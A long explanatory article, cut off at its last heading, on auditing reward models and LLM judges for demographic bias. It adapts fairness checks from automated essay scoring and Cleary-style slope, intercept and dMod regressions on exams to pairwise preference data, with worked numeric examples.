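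When the researchers pooled all 25 questions, models were slightly more similar to people who were White, male, at least 45 years old or had a bachelor's degree. The standardized differences ranged from 0.10 for gender to 0.25 for education, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The tests can't establish that a new sample would show the same pattern, because their tiny p-values came from random draws of the recorded answers. More draws make a p-value smaller without adding any people. The published statistics imply about 10,000 draws per group, but only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable amounts were non-White.

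The models' answers also varied much less than people's. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, the models almost always answered 24 hours. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how such uniformity affects agreement rates. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a model trained for extended reasoning and one by a model without that training. An LLM judge, which the researchers had tuned to match average human ratings of earlier stories, scored the same stories. The judge rated the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of pairs, while the students chose it in 55.2% of their comparisons. Individual students' rates ranged from 36.7% to 80%.

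The judge favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, so its agreement with each student must be within two percentage points of how often that student chose the reasoning model. It therefore agreed with one student about 80% of the time and with another about 37%, although it applied the same standard to both. If a preference for or against the reasoning model were more common in some demographic group, the judge's agreement would differ between groups for the same reason. The students' preferences also varied by model family. They chose DeepSeek-R1 over the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 only 42.9% of the time, while the judge favoured it in 95% of pairs.

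### How testing bodies check essay scorers

Automated essay scorers learn to predict the marks that human raters would give. Testing bodies commonly check them with the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of scores

If a group's essays average 2.0 from human raters and 2.2 from the machine, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.2. Unlike an agreement gap, the SMD shows whether the machine scores the group too high or too low.

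*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) attributes the usual limits to a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues. Under those limits, the SMD should be below 0.15 in either direction. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.

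Kappa also falls when the human raters are inconsistent, even if the machine predicts well. Casabianca and colleagues studied an alternative that estimates how well the machine predicts a response's true score, the average it would receive from many raters. This measure equals one minus the ratio of the prediction's mean squared error to the variance of true scores. It requires two human ratings for some responses, but most preference datasets have only one choice per pair.

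The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies the usual limits to named groups. An automated engine scored 9.7 million answers to the state's reading and writing tests, and human scores replaced the engine's for 28% of them. The agency compared human and machine scores on a random sample of about 917,000 answers. The table gives averages across questions, and a positive SMD means the engine gave higher scores than the human raters.

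| Students | SMD, two-point short answers | SMD, essay conventions | SMD, essay ideas | Exact agreement, essay ideas | Weighted kappa, essay ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 52.0% | 0.88 |
| Male | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| Black | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 56.8% | 0.88 |
| Latino | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 55.0% | 0.88 |
| White | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 | 50.8% | 0.87 |
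| Economically disadvantaged | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 56.2% | 0.88 |
| Emergent bilingual | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 57.3% | 0.87 |

All of these differences are far below 0.15. Opposite errors on different questions can cancel out in an average, so the agency also checked each question separately. One question, worth two points, missed the exact-agreement limit for male students and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Every other question met the limits for every group. The results may slightly overstate the engine's performance, because the sample includes some answers that the developers had used to train it.

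The last two columns show that a simple agreement rate can be misleading. On essay ideas, exact agreement was six points lower for White students than for Black students, but weighted kappa was almost the same. White students' scores were probably spread more evenly over the scale, which makes exact matches rarer even if the engine is just as accurate.

These checks treat the human raters as correct. If raters mark one group's essays too harshly and the engine learns to do the same, the SMD will be zero. The essay scorer's task is also easier than a reward model's, because it only has to reproduce one standard, which raters are trained to apply to everybody. Nobody asks whether students from different groups would rate the essays differently.

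### What LLM essay scorers add

LLM judges can differ greatly in how harshly they score without this showing up in agreement statistics. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points on average. Changing the model version moved scores by up to 133 points. A uniform shift in scores doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, but it can affect whether a student passes.

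A shift that differs between groups is more serious. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained a version of Gemma 3 on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and Gayed compared the model's scores for essays in the same band. German speakers' essays scored 0.55 standard deviations above the band average and French speakers' 0.32 above, while Japanese and Korean speakers' essays scored 0.34 below.

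The overall agreement rates barely show this pattern. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the same band as the raters. But within the medium band, it matched the raters on 64% of German speakers' essays and 92% of Japanese speakers' essays. Within the high band, it matched them on 86% of German speakers' essays and 52% of Japanese speakers' essays. When the model disagreed with the raters, it tended to place German speakers' essays in a higher band and Japanese speakers' essays in a lower one, and these errors produced similar overall rates.

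Gayed gives two possible explanations: the model may respond to features of writing that are linked to a first language but irrelevant to quality, or the essays in a band may not be equally good. Raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays may also have been closer to the top of their band, in which case even a perfect scorer would give them higher scores. The public data contain only the bands, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. The mix of languages in the training essays is a less likely cause, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52) but had opposite shifts.

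According to Gayed, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found a similar pattern with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The model gave all four language groups higher scores than human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers, with an SMD of 0.29, almost twice the usual limit. However, the model had been trained on essays from the same four groups, and the study did not separate the results by level.

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) lists three measures that other researchers use. Overall score accuracy compares the size of the machine's errors between groups. Overall score difference compares whether those errors make scores too high or too low, and conditional score difference does the same among students of similar ability. An abstract in Measurement Inc.'s *Research & Expertise* describes applying all three to essay scorers, including GPT-4o, and none was entirely free of differences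 between groups.

Telling the scorer a student's group can make its scoring worse, as it did for LLM judges. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) added demographic labels to the input of a small language model. The labels inflated its scores, and Black students, Hispanic students, English learners and students with disabilities had some of the largest increases. Inflated scores are a less accurate guide to who needs help, even though a higher mark may look like a benefit.

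A group average can hide errors that affect only a few people in the group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examined English learners' answers on California's science test. On the median question, only 3.8% earned the top score. A standard test set would contain at most about three such answers, too few to tell whether a scorer underrates strong English learners. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends collecting extra answers from small groups for this reason.

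Even in a large group, a good SMD can hide errors at both ends of the scale. Gayed's model moved 42% of the low-band essays up and 27% of the high-band essays down. In a group with both weak and strong writers, those errors could cancel, so that the model's average matched the raters' even though it scored the weakest writers too high and the strongest too low.

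## How does a slope and intercept test work on a reward model?

A regression compares predictions with outcomes at every score, so it reveals errors that cancel out in a group's average. Psychologists have long used regressions to check exams. The same test works on reward models, except that the intercept drops out of the equation when people choose between two responses. A group's distinct tastes appear instead in the weight its members give to features such as length.

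### The regression test for exams

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service studied whether the SAT, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades equally well for Black and White students. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) calls a test biased for a group if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup" when the test is used to predict the outcome it was designed to predict. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) quotes a fuller version from 1968, which refers to a common regression line, a single line through everyone's data that gives the expected grade for each exam mark. The test is biased if this line is consistently too high or too low for the group's members. Cleary added that "unfair" applies particularly when the prediction is too low.

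By this definition, one group can have lower marks than another without the test being biased, as long as people with the same mark later earn the same grades regardless of group.

Psychologists usually check this with the equation

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG.

Y is the criterion, such as a college grade, and X is the predictor, such as an exam mark. G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The reference group's line therefore has intercept b0 and slope b1, and the focal group's line has intercept b0 + b2 and slope b1 + b3. Each group beyond the second adds another G and another product of X and G to the equation.

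*Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes the standard sequence of tests. Each test compares two equations by R², the share of the variance in Y that an equation explains.

1. The omnibus test compares the full equation with Y = b0 + b1X. If adding G and XG explains no more variance than chance would, there is no evidence of bias.
2. The slope test compares the full equation with Y = b0 + b1X + b2G, to see whether the groups need different slopes.
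3. The intercept test compares Y = b0 + b1X + b2G with Y = b0 + b1X, to see whether the groups need different intercepts.

Suppose the reference group's grades follow the line 3.0 + 0.4X, where X is the exam mark in standard deviations above the mean. If the focal group's line is 2.8 + 0.4X, only the intercepts differ, and a college that applies the reference group's line to everyone will overpredict the focal group's grades by 0.2 at every mark. If the focal group's line is 3.0 + 0.2X, only the slopes differ, and the college will overpredict the focal group's grades at above-average marks (by 0.2 at X = 1) and underpredict them at below-average marks (by 0.2 at X = −1). A line fitted to both groups together usually lies closer to the larger group's line, so it overpredicts or underpredicts the smaller group's grades by more.

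When the slopes differ, b2 is only the distance between the lines at X = 0, so it changes when the zero point moves. A significant b2 in the full equation therefore doesn't show that the test overpredicts or underpredicts a group throughout the scale.

In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2023), Aguinis and Culpepper choose between the three equations by how well each predicts new data. A convenient approximation is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. The best equation by this criterion is the one with the lowest AIC. In their simulations, that equation generally also predicted new data best.

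### Why an agreement gap is weaker evidence

An exam can also correlate more strongly with grades in one group than in another, which psychologists call differential validity. This is different from differential prediction, because two groups can have different correlations but the same regression line. The line's slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of grades and divided by the standard deviation of exam scores.

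Aguinis and colleagues reproduce an example from a study by Rotundo and Sackett, in which an aptitude test predicted supervisors' ratings of 17,020 White and 6,296 African American workers. The correlation was 0.15 for White workers and 0.14 for African American workers. But African American workers' test scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.85 compared with 0.94 for White workers, so their slope was slightly higher, at 0.161 compared with 0.158. In another comparison from the same study, the correlation for 1,212 African American workers was a third lower than for White workers, but the slope was only 22% lower.

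An agreement gap between groups of users, like differential validity, depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula describes two groups perfectly. One group compares responses with a reward margin of 2 and agrees with the reward model 88% of the time. The other compares responses with a margin of 0.5 and agrees 62% of the time. The agreement gap is 26 percentage points, even though both groups would choose the higher-scoring response with the same probability if the margin were the same.

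### Regressing ratings on rewards

No published work seems to apply Cleary's whole sequence to reward models. The version below is newly derived from the exam regression and the Bradley-Terry formula, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

If people rated each response separately, the exam equation needs little change. Y is a person's rating, X is the response's reward, and G is the person's group. But rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale, so an auditor should first subtract the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, and each person's average rating for that prompt from their individual ratings.

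Skipping this step can create a false intercept difference. For example, if users mention their race or gender in their prompts, the shift in rewards that Demir and colleagues found will make the same rating correspond to a higher reward for some groups than for others.

Subtracting the averages also removes the real difference in intercepts between groups. This matters little, because the difference mostly reflects how generously people rate. If one group gives every response 10 points more than another group, a common line underpredicts its ratings, but both groups still prefer the same responses.

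The slope also reflects how people use the scale. If one person rates responses between 40 and 60, and another spreads the same ratings proportionally between 0 and 100, the first person's slope will be a fifth of the second's. An auditor can correct for this by dividing each person's ratings by the standard deviation of those ratings, but this also hides real differences in how much people care. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used ordinal regression for its rating scale, which keeps the order of the points without assuming they are equally spaced.

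With one question and one prediction, the prediction doesn't vary, so there is no slope to estimate. Patel and colleagues used a test without a slope for their legal questions. They treated a model family's answer as the baseline, estimated how far each demographic group deviated from it, and tested which deviation was smaller.

### Why the intercept vanishes for pairs

For choices between two responses, A and B, the criterion is the probability P that a person chooses A, and the predictor is the reward margin m (A's reward minus B's). A logistic regression puts the log-odds of choosing A in place of Y:

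log(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1m + b2G + b3mG.

If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly for everyone, b1 is 1 and the other coefficients are 0.

The two intercept terms, b0 and b2, must be zero if the order of the responses is arbitrary. If b0 were 0.3 and the two responses had equal rewards, the equation would give A a 57% chance of being chosen by the reference group. Swapping the labels would leave the margin at zero, so the old B, now labeled A, would also have a 57% chance. The two chances would add up to 114%, but they must add up to 100%, which happens only if b0 is zero. The same argument for the focal group shows that b0 + b2 is zero, so b2 is zero too.

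An exam has a group intercept because the group describes the person being scored. When a rater chooses between two responses, the group describes the rater, so anything it adds equally to the appeal of both responses cancels out. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applies this in ranking language models. It gives each model an adjustment for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group, and only the difference between the two models' adjustments affects the predicted choice.

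An intercept is meaningful when the order of the responses isn't arbitrary, for example when A is always the response on the left of the screen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats position in a list like home advantage in sport, and *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of AI data analysts by users' votes, controls for position. A group difference in this intercept would mean that one group chooses the left-hand response more often, regardless of content.

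If a dataset always lists the chosen response first, an intercept can explain all the choices without using the rewards. Auditors can avoid this by leaving out the intercept or shuffling the order of the responses in each pair.

### Finding a group's tastes in the features

A group's members may still consistently like something that the reward model undervalues, such as short answers. To find this, an auditor has to add a feature on which the two responses differ:

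log(P / (1 − P)) = b1m + b3mG + c1d + c2dG.

Here d is the feature's value for A minus its value for B. For length, d could be the difference in word count. For refusals, it could be 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise, and dialect could use the same coding. The coefficient c1 is the weight the reference group gives to the feature beyond its effect on the reward, and c2 is the extra weight the focal group gives to it. A nonzero c2 is a tilt towards or away from the feature.

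This tilt replaces the exam's intercept difference. If we keep only the pairs in which exactly one response is a refusal, and always call the refusal A, the order is no longer arbitrary and d is always 1. The equation then becomes the one with intercepts, where c1 is b0 and c2 is b2. If c2 is positive, a common curve underpredicts how often the focal group chooses refusals, by the same amount in log-odds at every margin.

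Suppose a reward model deducts half a point from every response in African American Language. If b1 is 1 and users in the focal group don't mind the dialect, their weight on it will be +0.5, which offsets the deduction. Users who dislike the dialect as much as the reward model penalises it will have a weight of zero.

The sequence of tests matches the exam version:

1. The omnibus test compares the full equation with b1m + c1d.
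2. The slope test compares the full equation with b1m + c1d + c2dG.
3. The tilt test, in place of the intercept test, compares b1m + c1d + c2dG with b1m + c1d.

Logistic regression has no direct equivalent of R², so these tests use the log-likelihood. If choices are independent and the groups don't differ, twice the improvement in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where people compare chatbots, already used several parts of this method. Its Bradley-Terry model predicted votes from which language models wrote the two responses and how the responses differed in length and formatting. An audit of a reward model would use the reward margin in place of the language models' identities. In some analyses, the study also capped extreme differences at the 1st and 99th percentiles so that a few unusual pairs could not dominate the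 results.

Polo, Wang and colleagues came closest to the full equation in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025). They assumed that an LLM judge's score equals the human preference score times a constant, plus a weighted sum of features such as length. This can be rearranged into a regression of people's choices on the judge's score and the features, with a test for each feature. They applied the method to six LLM judges and improved the predictions of human ratings. They didn't separate the raters into groups, so an audit has to add the products with G.

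Polo and colleagues also show how to get a margin from an LLM judge that gives only a verdict. The judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict. If it gives A 90% and B 10%, the margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. For a judge that writes out its reasoning first, they ran it several times and used the share of runs that gave each verdict as its probability. They added a small constant to each share because a unanimous verdict would otherwise produce an infinite margin.

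*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) runs the regression in the opposite direction, predicting a judge's score from a reference score, with extra terms for responses written by the judge itself or by models of the same type. This tests whether equally good responses get equal scores, while Cleary's regression tests whether equal scores predict equal outcomes. The paper's reference score is the average of the other judges' scores, which requires no human ratings but can't show whether a judge agrees with any group of people.

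### When the slopes differ

Suppose the regression gives a slope of 1.2 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group, with no tilt on any feature. At a margin of 1, the log-odds are 1.2 and 0.6, so the reference group chooses the higher-scored response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) = 77%, and the focal group with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)) = 65%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts 73% for both groups.

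| Reward margin | Bradley-Terry prediction | Reference group (slope 1.2) | Focal group (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 65% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 77% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 86% |

The reward model's predicted probabilities are too extreme for the focal group and not extreme enough for the reference group. A margin has to be twice as large in the focal group to correspond to the same probability of choosing the higher-scored response. But at every margin above zero, most people in both groups choose the higher-scored response. A developer who uses the rewards only to pick the best of several responses would pick the same one for either group, so the slope difference does little harm for that purpose. It would be harmful if the focal group's slope were close to zero, because the rewards would then barely predict the group's choices.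 It would also be harmful if the slope were negative, because most of the group would then prefer the lower-scored response.

The size of the margin matters more in training. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a larger margin leads to a larger change in behaviour. In this example, training would push the model further than the focal group's preferences support. A flat slope can also come from noisier choices, so it doesn't prove that the reward model misrepresents what the group wants.

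### When the agreement rates are equal

A tilt can be more harmful than a slope difference and still not show up in the agreement rates. Suppose both groups have a slope of 1, but the reference group likes long responses and the focal group likes short ones. Let d be 1 when A is longer and −1 when B is longer, and let its weight be +1.5 in the reference group and −1.5 in the focal group (so c1 is 1.5 and c2 is −3). Every pair has a margin of 1 in favour of one response. When that response is the longer one, the log-odds of choosing it are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 in the reference group and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the focal group.

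| Pairs | Agreement, reference group | Agreement, focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scored response is longer | 92% | 38% |
| Higher-scored response is shorter | 38% | 92% |
| Half of each | 65% | 65% |
| 70% longer, 30% shorter | 76% | 54% |

When half the pairs are of each kind, both groups agree with the reward model 65% of the time. A regression on the margin alone would also give both groups the same slope, about 0.62, so the reward model would appear unbiased. Yet 62% of the focal group rejects the higher-scored response when it is longer. If the model in training learns to write long responses because they score well, its responses will match this group's preferences less.

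In the last row, the higher-scored response is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and an agreement gap of 22 points appears although only the choice of pairs has changed. A regression on the margin alone would give slopes of 1.15 for the reference group and 0.17 for the focal group. The focal group responds to the margin as strongly as the reference group does and also dislikes long responses, but an auditor who saw only these slopes would conclude that the rewards barely predict its choices. Auditors should therefore add likely features, such as length, to the regression before they interpret a slope difference.

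An audit can't include every feature, and testing many of them will produce some false tilts by chance. It helps to name the main features in advance and correct for the number of tests. Polo and colleagues suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged features.

### Repeated people and prompts

The tests above treat every choice as independent, but choices by the same person, as in the PRISM audit, aren't. Several people may also judge the same pair of responses to a prompt, and one badly scored pair will then count against the reward model several times.

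A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating how much people and prompts vary, then comparing the group difference with that variation. *PLURAL* (2026) used one to compare a language model trained on values from different countries with an untrained baseline. It gave each participant and each question a random intercept, which is a shift in the log-odds assumed to come from a normal distribution. The estimated chance of preferring the trained model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though Brazil's estimate was not significantly above 50%.

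Random intercepts make sense in *PLURAL* because one of the two responses always came from the researchers' own model. When the order of the responses is arbitrary, a person's intercept cancels out for the same reason that a group's does. An audit of a reward model therefore needs random slopes, so that each person has their own weight on the margin and on each feature. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* used both random slopes and random intercepts for participants and questions.

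When several people judge the same pair, the auditor can also add a random effect for that pair, as long as the two responses keep the same labels for everyone. This effect captures whatever makes one response better than the rewards predict.

A simpler option is to keep the ordinary regression and calculate standard errors that account for each person making several choices. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws people at random with replacement, refits the regression to their choices and measures how much the coefficients vary. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* resampled pairs of stories 10,000 times and, separately, did the same for the students who judged them. It also fitted 18 mixed-effects models, but six estimated the variation between pairs as exactly zero, a common sign that a dataset is too small for the model.

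Its calculations also show how much data a group comparison needs. With all 420 votes pooled, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a preference about 7 percentage points away from 50%. It had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points between two sets of 140 votes. Detecting a difference of 5 points, about the size of the gap between regions for reward models, would take about 1,800 votes in each group, roughly 13 times as many. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it accounts for repeated pairs but not for differences between people.

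Coefficients from the two methods aren't directly comparable. A slope from a mixed-effects model describes a typical group member and is usually steeper than the slope for the whole group, because averaging over people with different tastes flattens the curve. Converting the results to probabilities and averaging those over people avoids this problem.

### How large is the difference?

A significance test doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. For exams, Nye and Sackett introduced an effect size called dMod in 2017. It is the average difference between the two groups' regression lines across the focal group's scores, in standard deviations of the criterion. RDocumentation's *compute_dmod_par*, the manual page for a program that calculates it, gives a formula equivalent to

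dMod = (1 / SD_R) ∫ f_F(X) [(b1_R − b1_F)X + (b0_R − b0_F)] dX.

R and F stand for the reference and focal groups, SD_R is the standard deviation of the reference group's criterion, and f_F(X) is the distribution of the focal group's scores. A positive value means the reference group's line overpredicts the focal group's results. If the integral covers the whole distribution, it equals the slope difference times the focal group's mean score, plus the intercept difference.

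The manual's example has a reference line of −0.05 + 0.5X, a criterion standard deviation of 1, and two focal groups, each with a mean score of −0.5. The first group's line is 0.05 + 0.5X, which differs only in intercept. Its dMod is −0.10, so the reference line underpredicts its results by a tenth of a standard deviation at every score. The second group's line is −0.05 + 0.3X, which differs only in slope. Its dMod is also −0.10, but the reference line underpredicts results for people with scores below zero and overpredicts them for people with scores above zero. An unsigned version of dMod, which averages the size of the errors regardless of direction, distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.10 for the first group and 0.18 for the second.

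dMod needs another adjustment for pairs. When the order of the responses is arbitrary, margins of +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the errors from a slope difference cancel exactly and the signed dMod is zero. To avoid this, the auditor fits the equation, then labels the higher-scored response A in every pair, calculates each group's probability of choosing A at the margins in the focal group's data, and averages the difference. With slopes of 1.2 and 0.6, and margins of 0.5 in half the pairs and 2 in the other half, the average difference is 11 percentage points. This is the agreement gap that would appear if both groups judged the same pairs. It can be left in percentage points, which are easier to understand than standard deviations of a yes-or-no choice.

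To test for a tilt, the auditor should use the label A for whichever response has more of the feature. In the example where both groups had 65% agreement, the reference group chooses the longer response 77% of the time and the focal group chooses it 23% of the time. The agreement gap is zero, but the groups differ by 55 points in how often they choose the longer response.

Reward margins rarely follow a normal distribution, so averaging over the observed margins is safer than using a formula for their distribution. RDocumentation's page for *compute_dmod_npar* describes a version of dMod for exams that does this, and its page for *compute_dmod* includes bootstrapped confidence intervals. Dahlke (2019) derived simpler estimates with standard errors in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*.

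Psychologists disagree about how much to rely on dMod. Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett presented it in 2022 as a complement to significance tests but then used it to judge whether bias was present. An audit can avoid the dispute by reporting both the tests and the effect size. The confidence interval is especially useful for small groups, where a test may miss even a large difference because there are too few people.

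### What an audit should report

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) argues that reports on LLM judges should include results for subsets of the data, checks for known biases, estimates of how far errors are correlated and a record of the procedure. For differences between groups of users, a minimal report would contain:

1. The number of people, pairs and choices in each group, how people's groups were recorded, and whether the groups judged the same pairs.
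2. The exact version of the reward model or judge. For a judge, this includes the prompt, the order of the responses and the method of turning verdicts into margins.
3. The distribution of margins and the agreement rate in each group.
4. The slope and the weight on each feature in each group, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated people and prompts.
5. The results of the omnibus, slope and tilt tests, with a list of every feature tested and any correction for multiple tests.
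6. The difference in choice probabilities on a common set of pairs, in percentage points, for the higher-scored response and for each main feature.

If a group has only a few members, like the three Sikhs in PRISM, the report should give the group's size and omit the slope.

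## What did decades of such tests on exams find, and how much was artifact?

Decades of regressions on exam scores gave nearly the same result. Slopes rarely differed between groups, and a single line fitted to everyone overpredicted the grades and job performance of Black and Hispanic people and underpredicted women's grades. Random error in exam scores creates some of the overprediction, but probably less than a third of it for Black college students. The finding that slopes rarely differed is weaker, because most studies had too few people to detect a difference.

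### The consensus

By 2003 this result was part of the professional guidance of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the American association for psychologists who study work and hiring. The Society told its members that "slope differences are rarely found" between White and African American or Hispanic test takers, and that when intercepts differ, predictions typically overestimate the minority group's performance. Aguinis and colleagues cite similar conclusions about personality tests, and about ethnic groups in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa.

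Most psychologists concluded that the tests weren't biased against minorities, because an employer who uses the same regression line for every group overestimates how well minorities will perform.

*Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern among more than 223,000 students at 171 American colleges. SAT scores and high school grades overpredicted first-year grades for underrepresented minorities and for students whose parents had less education. They slightly underpredicted women's grades and therefore overpredicted men's, because errors around a common regression line average out to zero. The studies that the paper reviews suggest that the tests aren't the main source of overprediction. For Black and Hispanic students, it is often worse when high school grades are the only predictor, and adding test scores usually reduces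 it.

### Too few people to find a slope difference

In 2010 Aguinis and colleagues argued that researchers had missed slope differences because their tests lacked power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for a power of 0.80. Smaller samples reduce power, and in four reviews of hiring studies published between 1950 and 1994, the typical sample was only 68 to 113 people.

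Very large samples can have low power too. In Rotundo and Sackett's study, the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.15 for 17,020 White workers and 0.10 for 1,212 African American workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study's power to detect a difference of this size was 0.101. The smaller group limits the precision, so a comparison of two averages would be about as precise with two groups of 2,263 as with these 18,232 workers. The calculation also assumed that the ratings had a reliability of only 0.52 and that employers had hired the top half of applicants. Reaching a power of 0.80 would have taken 32,000 African American workers, 90,000 White workers and ratings with a reliability of 0.90.

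A study can have low power because the difference it tests for is very small, so low power doesn't prove that it missed anything important. Rotundo and Sackett's comparison with 6,296 African American workers had a power of 0.051, barely above the test's 5% rate of false alarms, because the slopes were nearly equal.

Aguinis and colleagues had already argued that small differences can still affect many people. They estimated that a common line would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 African American workers. In the comparison with 6,296 African American workers, the direction reversed, and a common line would wrongly hire about 1,134 of them and wrongly reject about 2,451 White workers. These numbers are large mainly because the calculation put the cutoff near the average rating. With a correlation of 0.15, predicted ratings have a standard deviation of only about 0.15, so a tiny shift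 in the line moves many workers across the cutoff, although their expected performance hardly differs from that of workers who stay on the other side.

Their simulation is stronger evidence. They gave the slope and intercept differences the same true size, then checked how often the standard tests detected each one. One set of conditions used sample sizes common in hiring research, 300 or 400 people with 20% to 30% in the minority group, and each difference explained 1% of the variance in performance. The tests detected the slope difference 9% of the time and the intercept difference 88% of the time. The average estimate of the slope effect was a tenth of its true size, while the estimate of the intercept effect was 2.6 times too large. A researcher who ran such a study would usually report the consensus result, that intercepts differ but slopes don't, even though both differences were equally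 large.

Range restriction contributes to this. In the earlier example, the lines for the reference group (3.0 + 0.4X) and the focal group (3.0 + 0.2X) meet at the average mark. If a college admits only people with above-average marks, the focal group's grades are lower than the reference group's at every mark among admitted students. A few hundred students may be enough to show that the grades are lower, but not that the gap grows with the mark, so the difference in slopes looks like a difference in intercepts.

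Selecting students on marks alone makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them if the true relationship is a straight line. The estimates can be biased if a college also selects on something outside the equation, such as essays. The students it admits with low marks will tend to have written unusually good essays. If those students then earn better grades than their marks suggest, the line for admitted students will be flatter than the line for all applicants.

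### How random error separates two lines

The overprediction of minority performance has a possible explanation that involves no difference between the groups except their average scores. Let T be a person's true score, the average mark they would get over many sittings of the exam, and suppose that performance depends on it in the same way for everyone:

Y = β0 + β1T.

A single mark X also includes luck. Someone who scores well above their group's average has probably been lucky, so the best estimate of their true score lies between their mark and the group's average:

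expected T = rX + (1 − r)μ,

where r is the exam's reliability and μ is the group's average mark. Putting this into the equation for performance gives

expected Y = β0 + β1rX + β1(1 − r)μ.

Both groups have the same slope, β1r, but the last term depends on the group's average mark, so the intercepts differ by β1 × (1 − r) × (the difference in average marks).

If people with equal true scores perform equally well, the slope is 0.5, the reliability is 0.80 and the focal group's average score is one standard deviation lower, then the focal group's line is 0.5 × (1 − 0.80) × 1 = 0.10 standard deviations lower. For example, if the reference group averages 0 and the focal group averages −1, applicants from the two groups who both score 0 have expected true scores of 0 and −0.2, so their expected performance differs by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

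The intercept test should raise a false alarm in 5% of studies. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that under these conditions, with a fifth of the sample in the minority group, it does so in 11.7% of studies with 250 people and 45.8% of studies with 1,500. The rate rises with sample size because the shift is present in every sample and more data make it easier to detect. In their simulation, the rate rose above 80% in some conditions where the slopes also differed.

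But this error still affects anyone who has to act on the marks. A college never observes true scores, as Aguinis and Culpepper acknowledge. If it applies the reference group's regression line to everyone, the focal group's grades will be 0.10 standard deviations lower than it predicted. The intercept difference is an artifact only when someone takes it as evidence that equally able members of the two groups perform differently.

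Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, tested the consensus without the intercept test. Three numbers are enough for a basic version of the calculation: the gap between the groups' average test scores (dX), the gap between their average performance (dY), and the correlation between scores and performance (rXY). With both gaps in standard deviations,

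overprediction = dY − rXY × dX.

If the test gap is 1.0 and the correlation is 0.3, the reference group's line predicts a performance gap of 0.3. If the actual gap is 0.4, the line overpredicts the focal group's performance by 0.1. Berry and Zhao took their inputs from meta-analyses. For the correlation, they used the test's operational validity, which is adjusted for range restriction and for random error in the performance ratings, but not for random error in the test scores, since employers use the scores as they are. They found that tests still typically overpredicted African Americans' job performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the slopes differed.

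### Two conclusions from the same students

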